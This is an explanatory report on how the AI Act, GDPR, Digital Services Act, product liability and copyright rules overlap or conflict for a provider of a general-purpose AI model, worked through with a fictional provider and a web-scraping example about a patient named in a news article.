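# Conflicting EU obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models: the AI Act, data protection, platform, liability and copyright rules

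## The five sets of rules and what each asks of a model provider

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. In the European Union, the company that develops such a model and places it on the market under its own name is its provider. A provider must comply with five sets of rules: the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act (DSA), the Product Liability Directive and copyright law. EU legislators wrote these rules between 2001 and 2024 to address different concerns, and a record that a provider keeps to comply with one set may be one it should have deleted under another.

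The AI Act, the GDPR and the DSA are regulations, which apply directly in every member state. The product liability and copyright rules come from directives, which each member state has to write into its own law, so the details differ from country to country.

### What the laws attach to

Developers train models on very large collections of text, and often of images, sound and video, much of it copied from the public web. GPT-3, a 2020 model that is small by current standards, reportedly learned from at least 570 gigabytes of data, or about 300 billion words, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A collection on that scale will contain copyrighted works and personal data, which EU law defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person.

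During training, a program has the model predict what comes next in a passage, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve the prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The model consists of the weights and some code to run them, so it still works if the developer deletes the training data. The weights are not an archive of documents, but a trained model can sometimes reproduce passages or facts from its training data, which researchers call memorisation. Whether the weights therefore contain personal data or copies of books is one of the hardest legal questions in the field.

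Most people use a model through a service, such as a chatbot on a website, and the AI Act treats that service as an AI system distinct from the model inside it. The service's usage logs record what each person typed, what the model answered, and usually the account and the time. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, so the logs can be more sensitive than anything in the training data.

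The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to the model on the market. The GDPR applies to personal data wherever they are held, certainly in the training data and the logs and possibly in the weights. Copyright applies to copies of protected works in the training data, in the model's answers or perhaps in the weights. The DSA applies to the service. Product liability applies to whatever the company sold, but only after someone has been harmed.

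### The example provider

A fictional company, "the example provider", will serve as the test case from here on. It spent more than 10^25 arithmetic operations on training its model, the level above which the AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk. It releases the model in the EU on 1 March 2027, together with a chatbot that has 50 million monthly users there. Those users hold 300 million conversations a month, or six each, and the company keeps each log for 30 days. On any given day it therefore holds roughly 300 million conversations. By the release date all five sets of rules apply to it:

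| Law | Who enforces it | Heaviest sanction | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), rules for general-purpose models | The European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| GDPR (Regulation 2016/679) | National data protection authorities | 4% of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher; a ban on the processing | 25 May 2018 |
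| DSA (Regulation 2022/2065) | National Digital Services Coordinators; the Commission for very large services | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | 17 February 2024 |
| Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) | Injured people, in national courts | Compensation, with no ceiling | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Copyright directives (2001/29 and 2019/790) | Rightholders, in national courts | Injunctions and damages | National laws due by 22 December 2002 and 7 June 2021 |

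The fixed amounts in the table matter only to companies with turnover below €500 million, the point at which 3% equals €15 million and 4% equals €20 million. A company with €10 billion in turnover faces maximum fines of €300 million under the AI Act, €400 million under the GDPR and €600 million under the DSA.

### The AI Act

The AI Act is meant to make AI on the European market safe and trustworthy. Like product-safety law, it sets duties according to how risky the product is. It covers providers wherever they are based, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes explicit. How much a provider must do depends on two thresholds for the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* classifies a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations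 and it can generate language. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes systemic risk, though a provider may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission is reviewing the 10^25 figure and can change it. According to the Commission, a company that only modifies or fine-tunes someone else's model does not automatically become a provider.

Article 53 of the AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models four duties. They must keep technical documentation on the model, including how it was trained and tested, ready for the authorities. They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. And they must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using a template from the AI Office. Providers that release their weights and other key information under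 a free and open-source licence are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. The example provider would therefore still have all four duties if it published its weights.

Systemic risk has a particular meaning here. It refers to large-scale harm, to public health, security or fundamental rights for instance, that stems from the capabilities of the most advanced models. For these models, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* adds four more duties:

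- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing (red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make the model behave harmfully);
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the whole Union;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

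The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold. The example provider will probably learn this during training, well before March 2027. A duty that starts so early fits awkwardly with the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models in research and development before they reach the market, but the duty would make little sense if it started only at release.

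Most large developers show compliance through the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts drew up in 2025. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Signing can also help a company that is fined, because the Commission must take its commitments under the code into account when setting the amount.

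The Commission could not penalise providers during the first year of the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information and access to a model for evaluation, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101 of the Act, it can fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" breaches the Act, gives false or incomplete information, ignores a requested measure or refuses access to the model. The provider can see the preliminary findings and respond to them, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

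It is unclear how strictly the AI Office will enforce the rules. The European Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only if those fail. The office's resources are also modest. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff, including 34 in the team for regulation and compliance and 38 in the team for AI safety, and the Commission has proposed adding 38 more. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early use of the new powers, wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. If it does, the example provider would probably be among the first it examines.

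Because the company also runs a chatbot, it is the provider of an AI system as well as of a model. The transparency rules require it to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to put machine-readable marks on generated images, video and audio (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). The Commission, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, share enforcement of the Act as a whole.

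### The GDPR

According to IAPP's *EU Digital Laws* (2026), the GDPR directly protects a fundamental right, while the AI Act regulates product safety with some concern for individual rights. The GDPR's main duties fall on the controller, whoever decides why and how to process personal data. The example provider is the controller for the training data it collects and for its chatbot's logs. The GDPR also applies to a company outside the EU if it offers its service to people there.

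A controller needs a legal basis for everything it does with personal data. For model training, companies usually rely on legitimate interest, which permits processing without consent unless the person's interests override the controller's. Processing special category data, on matters such as health, ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation, is prohibited by default and needs a further justification. The controller must also collect no more data than it needs, use them only for purposes compatible with the original one, and delete them when that purpose no longer requires them (storage limitation).

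People can also ask what data a company holds about them, have errors corrected, object to the processing, and in many cases have their data erased. The controller must secure the data, carry out an impact assessment before any high-risk processing, and keep records of its processing. If personal data leak, it must tell the authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

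Each member state has its own data protection authority. Under the one-stop-shop mechanism, a company with its main establishment in one member state deals chiefly with the authority there, which consults the others. The European Data Protection Board, made up of all the authorities, settles their disputes. A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority and may have to deal with each authority separately. The 4% ceiling on fines applies to breaches of the basic principles and of people's rights. For organisational failures, such as poor security or a late breach notice, the ceiling is 2% or €10 million. An authority can also order a company to stop processing data or to erase them, which for a model in daily use could cost far more than the fine. Individuals can sue for compensation.

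### The Digital Services Act

The DSA aims to make online services safer, mainly by curbing illegal content and holding companies that carry other people's content accountable for how they handle it. A hosting service, which stores content for its users, must let anyone report illegal material, explain its decisions to remove or restrict content, and alert the police if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. An online platform, which also spreads that content to the public, must meet these duties and also handle complaints, protect minors and disclose more about its recommendations and advertising.

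The DSA's most demanding rules apply to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large. The threshold is an average of 45 million monthly active users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. A designated service must assess its systemic risks at least once a year, reduce them, pay for an independent audit and give data to vetted researchers. The AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but in the DSA it covers risks from the design, functioning and use of a service, such as the spread of illegal content or effects on elections, and does not depend on how much computation went into a model.

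With 50 million monthly users, the example provider's chatbot exceeds the DSA's size threshold for extra duties. Those duties would apply only if the chatbot is also a kind of service that the DSA covers, which is contested, and they would begin four months after the Commission notified the company of its designation. The Commission alone enforces the extra duties, while the Digital Services Coordinator in the company's home member state usually enforces the rest. A false or misleading answer to an information request can by itself bring a fine of up to 1% of turnover.

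### Product liability

The directive on product liability entitles a person to compensation for harm from a defective product without having to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The EU has had such a law since 1985, but for decades lawyers argued over whether software was a "product". Under the 2024 directive, software is a product, AI included, although free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. The manufacturer of a component can be liable as well as the maker of the finished product, so a model provider may have to pay for harm from an application that another company built on its model.

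Only individuals can claim. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not for property or data they use only for work. Psychological harm is especially relevant to chatbots, whose users may talk to them for hours about their troubles.

The liability directive indirectly requires the provider to make its product as safe as people are entitled to expect, and to keep it so through updates for as long as the product remains under the company's control. There is no regulator and nobody to file a report with. The directive also makes it easier for claimants to obtain internal documents and prove their case. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. The example provider's model comes to market less than three months after that date, so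 it falls entirely under the new rules.

### Copyright

Two directives matter most for copyright. Directive 2001/29 gives authors and other rightholders the exclusive right to allow or forbid copies of their work and its communication to the public. Directive 2019/790 limits that right, among other things through the text and data mining exception in Article 4, which lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them automatically, unless the rightholder has reserved the right. For works on the web, the reservation must be machine-readable.

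Downloading a web page for a training set makes a copy, so a provider needs a licence or an exception for each work in the set. In practice, it must recognise and respect rightsholders' reservations. It also has to monitor the model's output, because an answer that repeats a song lyric or a news article may be a new copy.

Rightholders enforce copyright rules themselves, in national courts, and there is no EU-wide maximum fine. A court can order the company to stop and award damages that reflect the rightholder's losses or the licence fee the company should have paid. The AI Act adds a separate route, since the copyright policy required by Article 53 must in particular deal with reservations of rights under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive. The AI Office could therefore fine a provider for having no proper policy before any court has found an infringement. A provider with an exemplary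 policy can still lose to a publisher in court.

### Where the Digital Omnibus stands

Some of these rules are changing. On 19 November 2025 the Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. One part covers the AI Act and the other covers data, privacy and cybersecurity law, and one has advanced much faster than the other.

The AI part is already law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, entered into force on 27 July. It is best known for delaying the rules for certain high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products to August 2028. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments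 Enter Into Force* notes that the regulation does not suspend or defer the duties that already applied to general-purpose models.

It does change two things that matter to the example provider. From December 2026 the AI Act bans AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers a general chatbot if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no reasonable safeguards against it. The regulation also lets providers of AI models process special category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, a narrow permission that only providers of high-risk systems had before. In the recitals, the explanatory part of the text, the legislators call it important that supervisors avoid "overlaps, inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement" between AI rules and other laws. But a recital creates no duty, and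 a provider cannot invoke it when two authorities disagree.

The data part is still a proposal. It would amend the GDPR, the EU's cookie rules and the rules on reporting security incidents, among other things. The Council, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Its text would state in the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI, and it would extend the deadline for reporting a data breach from 72 to 96 hours. It would leave the GDPR's definition of personal data unchanged, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

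The negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission, known as the trilogue, cannot begin in earnest until the European Parliament settles its own position. *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy organisation noyb, covers more than 1,000 amendments that members of Parliament have tabled to the GDPR and cookie provisions alone. In November a broad coalition of civil-society groups urged legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights to simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). Cornelißen, citing the news site netzpolitik.org, expects Parliament's position in February 2027. The trilogue would still have to follow, so the law will almost certainly not be in force on 1 March, and the example provider should plan its release around the GDPR as it now stands.

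## How to tell a real conflict from a duplicated duty

Two of the five sets of rules will often apply to the same record or task of the example provider. Usually the provider can obey both but has to do some of the work twice. Sometimes it cannot obey both, or can do so only for a time. People who argue about EU digital law tend to call all of these cases "conflicts", which makes it hard to tell those that need a change in the law from those that only need a shared form.

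### Sorting a pair of duties

Two duties conflict directly if obeying one breaches the other. They conflict indirectly if obeying one destroys the means or the evidence the company needs to obey the other. Duplicated duties only make the company repeat work, such as describing the same event to two authorities.

Two duties conflict directly if no course of action meets the minimum that each requires for a particular record on a particular day. They conflict indirectly if the provider can meet both that day, but obeying one could leave it unable to obey the other later. Otherwise, the duties are duplicated.

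Most mistakes come from overstating one of the duties. The AI Act requires the example provider to track serious incidents, but not to keep every conversation. If that duty is misread as "keep all logs", it appears to conflict directly with the GDPR. The actual duty creates an indirect conflict, which the provider can often avoid by acting early.

Some pairs of rules can be excluded before applying the test. The text and data mining exception permits a company to copy a web page, while the GDPR may forbid it to collect the names on that page. The company can comply with both by leaving out the names, because the exception permits copying but does not require it. A duty can also be unwelcome without conflicting with another rule. A provider that documents a failed safety test for the AI Office creates a record that an injured person might obtain in court, but no law forbids the provider to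 create it.

| One duty | The other duty | Kind | What settles or eases it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: assess and reduce the model's systemic risks | DSA: assess and reduce a very large service's systemic risks | Duplicated | Recital 118 of the AI Act presumes the AI Act duty fulfilled where the DSA process covers the risk |
| AI Act: report serious incidents | GDPR: report data breaches | Duplicated | Little so far; the recipients and deadlines differ |
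| AI Act: secure the model and its infrastructure | GDPR: secure personal data | Duplicated | One security programme can serve both |
| AI Act: publish a summary of the training content | GDPR: tell people how the company uses their data | Duplicated | One inventory of sources can feed both, but the summary does not replace the notice |
| Copyright: respect rightholders' reservations | GDPR: collect no more personal data than necessary | Duplicated | One list of excluded websites can do part of both jobs |
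| AI Act: assess risks to fundamental rights, which may include discrimination | GDPR: do not process special category data | Direct, if the test needs real people's data | Invented test profiles, or the 2026 permission for bias detection |
| AI Act: give the Commission the information it demands | GDPR: erase a person's data on request | Direct, if both concern the same record | Article 17(3) of the GDPR |
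| AI Act: track serious incidents | GDPR: delete logs the company no longer needs | Indirect | Set aside the relevant logs as soon as an incident comes to light |
| Product liability: disclose evidence when a court orders it | GDPR: delete data the company no longer needs | Indirect | The GDPR's exception for legal claims, if the company foresees the claim in time |
| DSA: protect minors on online platforms | GDPR: collect no more personal data than necessary | Indirect | Age checks that do not identify the user |

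Both direct conflicts will rarely arise. Many bias tests can use invented profiles, and an erasure request conflicts with a Commission demand only if both concern the same conversation.

Combining the duplicated duties saves a company more work in some cases than in others. In the draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) suggests that companies skip websites that clearly oppose scraping. A crawler that respects copyright reservations already does much of this. But the company still has to check copyright and data protection separately, because a reservation can cover a page with no personal data, and the GDPR protects people named on a page even if its owner allows crawling.

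### How EU law settles a collision

Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves data protection law and the confidentiality of communications unaffected, with narrow exceptions for bias detection and for supervised test environments called sandboxes. Without this provision, the AI Act, from 2024, would often prevail over the GDPR, from 2016, because lawyers normally apply the later and more specific of two conflicting laws of equal rank. Article 2(5) likewise preserves the liability shield in the DSA, which protects companies that carry other people's content as long as they do not know that it is illegal and act promptly once they do. Complying with the AI Act therefore gives a provider no defence under the GDPR, and breaching the AI Act does not remove the DSA shield from a provider that has it.

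Such "without prejudice" clauses appear throughout the EU's digital laws. *Without Prejudice to What?* (Wünschelbaum, October 2026) points out that they set aside the usual rule but do not explain how two laws can govern the same data. Wünschelbaum advises Hamburg's data protection authority but was writing in a personal capacity. The standard answer is to interpret the laws so that a company can obey both. In its report on the consultation about its DSA guidelines, the EDPB (2026) repeats its position that the DSA and the GDPR have equal rank and that authorities must interpret them compatibly. The same reasoning should apply to the AI Act, which is also a regulation.

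The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights ranks above all five sets of rules. It protects personal data, intellectual property, freedom of expression, the freedom to run a business and the right to a fair trial, and courts have to weigh these against one another. *Promusicae* (2008) was an early conflict between copyright and data protection, in which an association of music producers wanted the telecoms company Telefónica to identify customers who were sharing music files. The Court of Justice held that EU law neither required member states to make companies disclose such names in civil cases nor prevented them from doing so, and that member states had to strike a fair balance. Any limit on data protection must also have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and be proportionate. This approach is sensible, but a company cannot plan much around it because it learns where the balance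 lies only after a court has ruled.

The GDPR's own exceptions are more useful. Article 6(1)(c) allows a company to process personal data where this is necessary to comply with a legal obligation. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), for example, the DSA's duty to protect minors can be such an obligation. Article 17(3) removes the right to erasure in certain cases, including where EU or national law requires the company to process the data and where the company needs the data for legal claims. Article 23 allows legislators to restrict people's rights, within limits, for aims such as public security, but a company can rely on it only by pointing to a law that makes the restriction. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models would be hard to read as such a law, because Article 2(7) of that Act leaves the GDPR unaffected.

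This does not make all processing lawful. Article 6(1)(c) supplies a legal basis, but not the further justification that Article 9 requires for special category data, and a great many of the example provider's stored conversations will mention somebody's health.

### Whether a promise under the Code is a legal obligation

Suppose the example provider has signed the Code of Practice and wants to meet its safety commitments by analysing a sample of conversations for signs of dangerous use. Users have a right to object if the company's legal basis is legitimate interest, but not if it is a legal obligation. When a user objects, the company must stop using that person's data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. If one user in a thousand objected, it would have 50,000 objections to assess.

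The argument against treating the Code as a legal obligation is that Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR covers obligations to which the company is subject under EU or national law, and nobody has to sign the Code. The AI Act imposes the same duties on Google, which has signed, and Meta, which has not, so the duties come from the Act.

A company can leave the Code, so it is difficult to see how the Code could oblige it in the sense of Article 6(1)(c). One objection is that the Court of Justice reads "law" broadly, in cases that Wünschelbaum collects. In the most recent, *NTH Haustechnik* (2026), the Court accepted that a court's own legal obligation under Article 6(1)(c) could rest on case law, provided that the case law was clear, precise and foreseeable, set out the conditions for using the data, and was proportionate to an aim in the public interest. Perhaps a published code that the AI Act provides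 for could meet that standard too. But case law, unlike the Code, binds people who never agreed to it.

A better version of the reply relies on Article 55 of the AI Act and uses the Code only to show what the article requires in practice. Article 55 certainly binds the example provider. It requires the company to assess systemic risks and track serious incidents, but does not specify whose data the company may use, how much or for how long. Under the case law that Wünschelbaum describes, a source that serves as the legal basis must itself define the scope of the interference, and broadly worded purposes cannot justify indiscriminate collection. Article 55 therefore probably supports keeping the conversations connected with a particular serious incident, but it is a weak basis for scanning all users' conversations.

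That leaves legitimate interest, which the Court considered in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling. The German credit agency SCHUFA kept for three years its records of people's release from their debts, in line with an industry code that a data protection authority had approved. The public insolvency register deleted the same records after six months. The Court gave weight to the legislature's chosen period and held that a code cannot allow anything that the GDPR's balancing test would not. Article 55 can therefore help the example provider show that its interest in safety is serious, while the Code can do little more than describe good practice.

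The sceptics are right about the Code, but legitimate interest can still support proportionate monitoring by signatories. The Code also creates no direct conflict, because a signatory that cannot lawfully keep one of its promises can drop it and show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

### How much of the friction is duplication

*Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament's industry committee, concludes that each law is well targeted but that together they create significant complexity, which burdens European companies and delays products. Much of the complexity it describes is duplication. Its main example is the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, which often overlaps with the GDPR's data protection impact assessment.

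That example has limited relevance to a model provider. The AI Act requires the assessment only from certain organisations that use high-risk systems, such as public bodies, and the duty begins on 2 December 2027, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The provider in the example would have to carry out an assessment only if it used such a system itself.

Graux and colleagues also describe something closer to a direct conflict. People keep their rights to see, correct and erase their data, but neither law offers a workable way to exercise them once training has spread the data across a model's weights. They think stored prompts raise the same problem, because a company cannot erase them selectively without damaging the system's integrity. The argument is persuasive for weights but much less so for stored prompts, which are database records that a company can normally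 delete one at a time without touching the rest.

Their evidence is legal analysis and a literature review, which can show that two provisions overlap but not how many hours a company spends on the overlap or whether it delayed any product. Their claims about delay and lost competitiveness are plausible but largely unmeasured. They also left liability and copyright out of scope, so they do not cover the pairs of duties that lead to litigation.

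Graux and colleagues cite a 2024 legal analysis, *The AI Act between Digital and Sectoral Regulations*, which the law scholar Philipp Hacker wrote for the Bertelsmann Foundation, a German think tank. They cite it for a gap in the original AI Act, whose permission for bias detection did not cover generative AI, which also carries a risk of discrimination. The amending regulation of July 2026 has since closed much of that gap, but some practitioners are still dissatisfied. In Roccia's *A view from Brussels*, Stephan Geering, a compliance officer at the education software company Blackboard, comments that "the balance isn't quite right yet."

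Supporters of simplification first point to the burden of compliance. *A Digital Omnibus* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), a study for Parliament's internal market committee, cites the Commission's estimate that the Digital Omnibus could save businesses at least €1 billion a year in administrative costs. The estimate covers both parts of the package and all kinds of business, so it cannot show what a model provider would save. Industry generally welcomes the measures to streamline procedures, such as a single portal for reporting security incidents. Graux and colleagues add that small companies suffer most, because multinationals can absorb compliance costs more easily.

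Civil-society groups reply that parts of the package weaken rights in the name of simplification. For instance, the proposal would let companies refuse or charge for people's requests to see their data if the companies consider the requests excessive or made for purposes other than data protection. Critics told Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė that people use this right to hold companies accountable in other ways, such as in disputes with an employer, and that companies would have to guess their motives. When the member states backed a change to the GDPR for AI in October, noyb called it "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026).

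Data protection authorities take a position between these camps. In a joint opinion, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supported the aims of the AI part of the Omnibus. In another, on the data part, they opposed a narrower definition of personal data and questioned the changes on AI training and access requests, according to Techzine's *European regulators criticize weakening GDPR*. The EDPB generally thinks companies can comply with the existing laws at the same time. It also argues that collecting less personal data can help a very large platform reduce the systemic risks it must manage under the DSA.

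The EDPB's view is strongest where duties are duplicated. Where they conflict, it usually answers that processing is lawful if it is necessary and proportionate, and that the company must demonstrate this. A company can follow that rule, but it bears the risk of misjudging what is necessary and proportionate.

Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė recommend that Parliament separate measures that only remove duplication from those that alter how the main safeguards work. This seems right, because merging two forms takes nothing away from anyone, while lawmakers who resolve a direct conflict have to decide whose interest gives way. There may be good reasons to write into the GDPR that companies can rely on legitimate interest to train AI, but that is a decision about rights and should be argued as one.

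### Who decides when regulators disagree

If the AI Office wanted the example provider to analyse more conversations and a data protection authority ordered it to analyse fewer, no single body could settle the dispute. The EDPB resolves disputes only between data protection authorities. The provider would have to challenge the Commission's decision before the EU courts and the authority's decision before a national court, which could refer questions to the Court of Justice.

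*Meta v Bundeskartellamt* is the leading case on how regulators should cooperate. In 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, barred Meta from combining Facebook users' data with data from Meta's other services and from outside websites without the users' consent. It did so partly because it thought the practice broke the GDPR, which it does not enforce. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a competition authority may examine GDPR compliance when this is necessary to establish an abuse of market power. But it cannot depart from a decision that a data protection authority or the Court has already made on the same or similar conduct. If in doubt, it must consult the data protection authority, and may proceed alone if it gets no answer within a reasonable time.

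The ruling concerned competition law, but it rests on the principle of sincere cooperation, which applies across EU law. The *Joint paper by the members of the HLG on Artificial Intelligence*, from the DMA High-Level Group of digital regulators, reads it as covering both national and EU authorities. On that reading, the AI Office would also have to consult data protection authorities before taking a view on the GDPR. The example provider could then ask the two regulators to consult each other before it obeyed an order from one that it thought the other would reject. This step is useful but slow. Meta waited more than four years for the Court's answer.

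Regulators also have trouble sharing information. At a meeting in Dublin in July, the EDPB (2026) asked the Commission to propose a clear legal basis for regulators in different fields to exchange information, including confidential information. It followed up with a letter in November, and on 2 December it published the final version of a *Template for Cross-Regulatory Cooperation Agreements*. Until a law provides that basis, the example provider should expect to give two regulators the same documents and perhaps receive different answers.

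The Commission and the EDPB have promised joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact, but do not appear to have published even a draft by early December 2026. In November 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, expected the guidelines early in 2026 (Bertuzzi and Brandstätter 2025, *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year*). In March 2026 an EU official said a draft would come within months (Bertuzzi 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*). Before the summer, Roccia still thought a final version was possible by the end of the year.

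Gintarė Pažereckaitė, an EDPB legal officer, said that the joint guidelines would cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. They may let companies combine the two impact assessments in one document. That would reduce duplication, but guidelines do not bind courts, and these would not cover copyright or product liability. The EDPB took a year to finalise its draft guidelines on the DSA. At that pace, the example provider will release its model on 1 March 2027 before the joint guidelines are final, and will need to write down how it reconciles the two laws for each pair of duties.

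## Collecting web data for training and for live answers

The example provider's crawler, a program that visits web pages and stores copies of them, starts work long before the release on 1 March 2027. Suppose that in autumn 2026 it copies a free-to-read article in a regional newspaper about a rural clinic that is about to close. The article names a patient, Anna Berg, who is not a public figure, and mentions that she has multiple sclerosis. The company has to check its copy against copyright law, then the GDPR, then the AI Act, and check again if the chatbot later fetches the article to answer a question about the clinic.

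### Copyright and the mining exception

The journalist has copyright in the article, and Article 15 of Directive 2019/790 gives press publishers a separate right over the online use of their publications. Without a licence, the company has to rely on the text and data mining exception. Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training* points out that this exception covers only copies made for mining. The company must also have lawful access to the article, and the rightholders must not have reserved their rights.

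Access to the clinic article is lawful because it is open to everyone. It is harder to determine whether a publisher has validly reserved its rights. Publishers who want to keep crawlers out mostly use robots.txt, a small file that lists which parts of a website crawlers may visit. Others only forbid AI training in their terms of use, and German courts have disagreed about whether that is enough. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that compiles image datasets, for copying a photograph from an agency's website whose terms prohibited automated copying. Mondaq's *Text and data mining for AI training* reports that the first court thought an ordinary sentence might count as machine-readable if technology could detect it. In December 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg rejected that view, holding that machines must be able to interpret the reservation and that Kneschke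 had not shown that they could in 2021.

The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on any of this. Its first case on generative AI is *Like Company v Google*, in which a Hungarian publisher claims that Google used its articles to train Gemini and to answer users' questions. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion in the case on 3 November 2026. Advocates General independently advise the Court before the judges deliberate, and the judges often follow their advice but do not have to.

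The Advocate General advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, according to the CJEU press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). There was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and training is not an "online use" that Article 15 protects. He answered the questions anyway, for completeness, and concluded that the mining exception permits training on protected works as a rule. The exception has limits, which Cornelißen lists in *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026). Developers may not collect from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites or circumvent technical protection. They must respect robots.txt, and a reservation in the terms of use may also count if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. Szpunar warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of these views on hypothetical matters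 are provisional.

The Hamburg ruling and the opinion differ less than they appear to, since both depend on what crawlers can do. In 2021 a crawler could interpret little of a website's terms. In 2026 a company can pass them to a language model, and a company that sells such a model will struggle to persuade a court that machines cannot understand "no AI training". The example provider should treat that sentence as a reservation. Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code* proposes instead that open pages should need a machine-readable reservation, while a human-readable one would be enough for pages behind access controls. Under that rule, a sentence in the newspaper's terms would not protect the clinic article unless that sentence was machine-readable.

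Before the opinion, the *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warned that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy, in which non-European multinationals offer AI as a service and creators still lack a say or a fair share of the revenue. Following the opinion would avoid general licensing for training, but a newspaper that never reserved its rights would have no claim to payment.

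### Anna Berg's data under the GDPR

Anna Berg does not control the newspaper's robots.txt file. The newspaper can publish her name under the journalism exemptions that Article 85 of the GDPR requires member states to provide, but a company that trains a model cannot rely on them and needs its own legal basis.

The most detailed guidance is the draft on web scraping that the EDPB adopted on 7 July 2026. The consultation closed on 30 October, and Reed Smith does not expect a final version before the end of the year (*EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, 2026). The draft covers companies that scrape the web for generative AI, hire someone to do it or reuse a dataset that someone else scraped. The example provider remains the controller if it gives a scraping firm precise instructions. If it buys a finished dataset, it is responsible for its own use of the data, and the seller is responsible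 for the original collection.

The EDPB almost entirely rules out consent for large-scale scraping, because the company has no contact with the people concerned. PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026) explains that people do not agree to AI training by putting information on an open page, even if the page lacks a robots.txt file. The lack of an opt-out therefore lets the company copy the clinic article under copyright law's mining exception, but it does not count as Anna Berg's consent to the use of her data.

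That leaves legitimate interest, which has three conditions. First, the company must have a lawful, real and precisely defined interest. The EDPB accepts developing an AI model as such an interest, even before the company has settled on a final use. Second, the processing must be necessary, so the company must consider narrower collection, artificial data or pseudonyms. For example, an article about a clinic closure may be useful for training, but a patient's name in it is probably unnecessary.

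The third condition, the balancing test, is the difficult one. The company must weigh its interest against the effect on people, including the fear of surveillance that might stop them from speaking freely and the difficulty of removing their data from a trained model. It must also consider what they could reasonably expect. The EDPB contrasts a platform that tells users others may scrape their posts, where they can expect scraping, with one that blocks scrapers and forbids AI training, where they cannot. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* notes that growing awareness of generative AI may count in the company's favour, but expectations vary with the kind of website. A patient who appears in a local newspaper probably expects her neighbours to read the story, but it is hard to argue that she expects a company to train a model on it.

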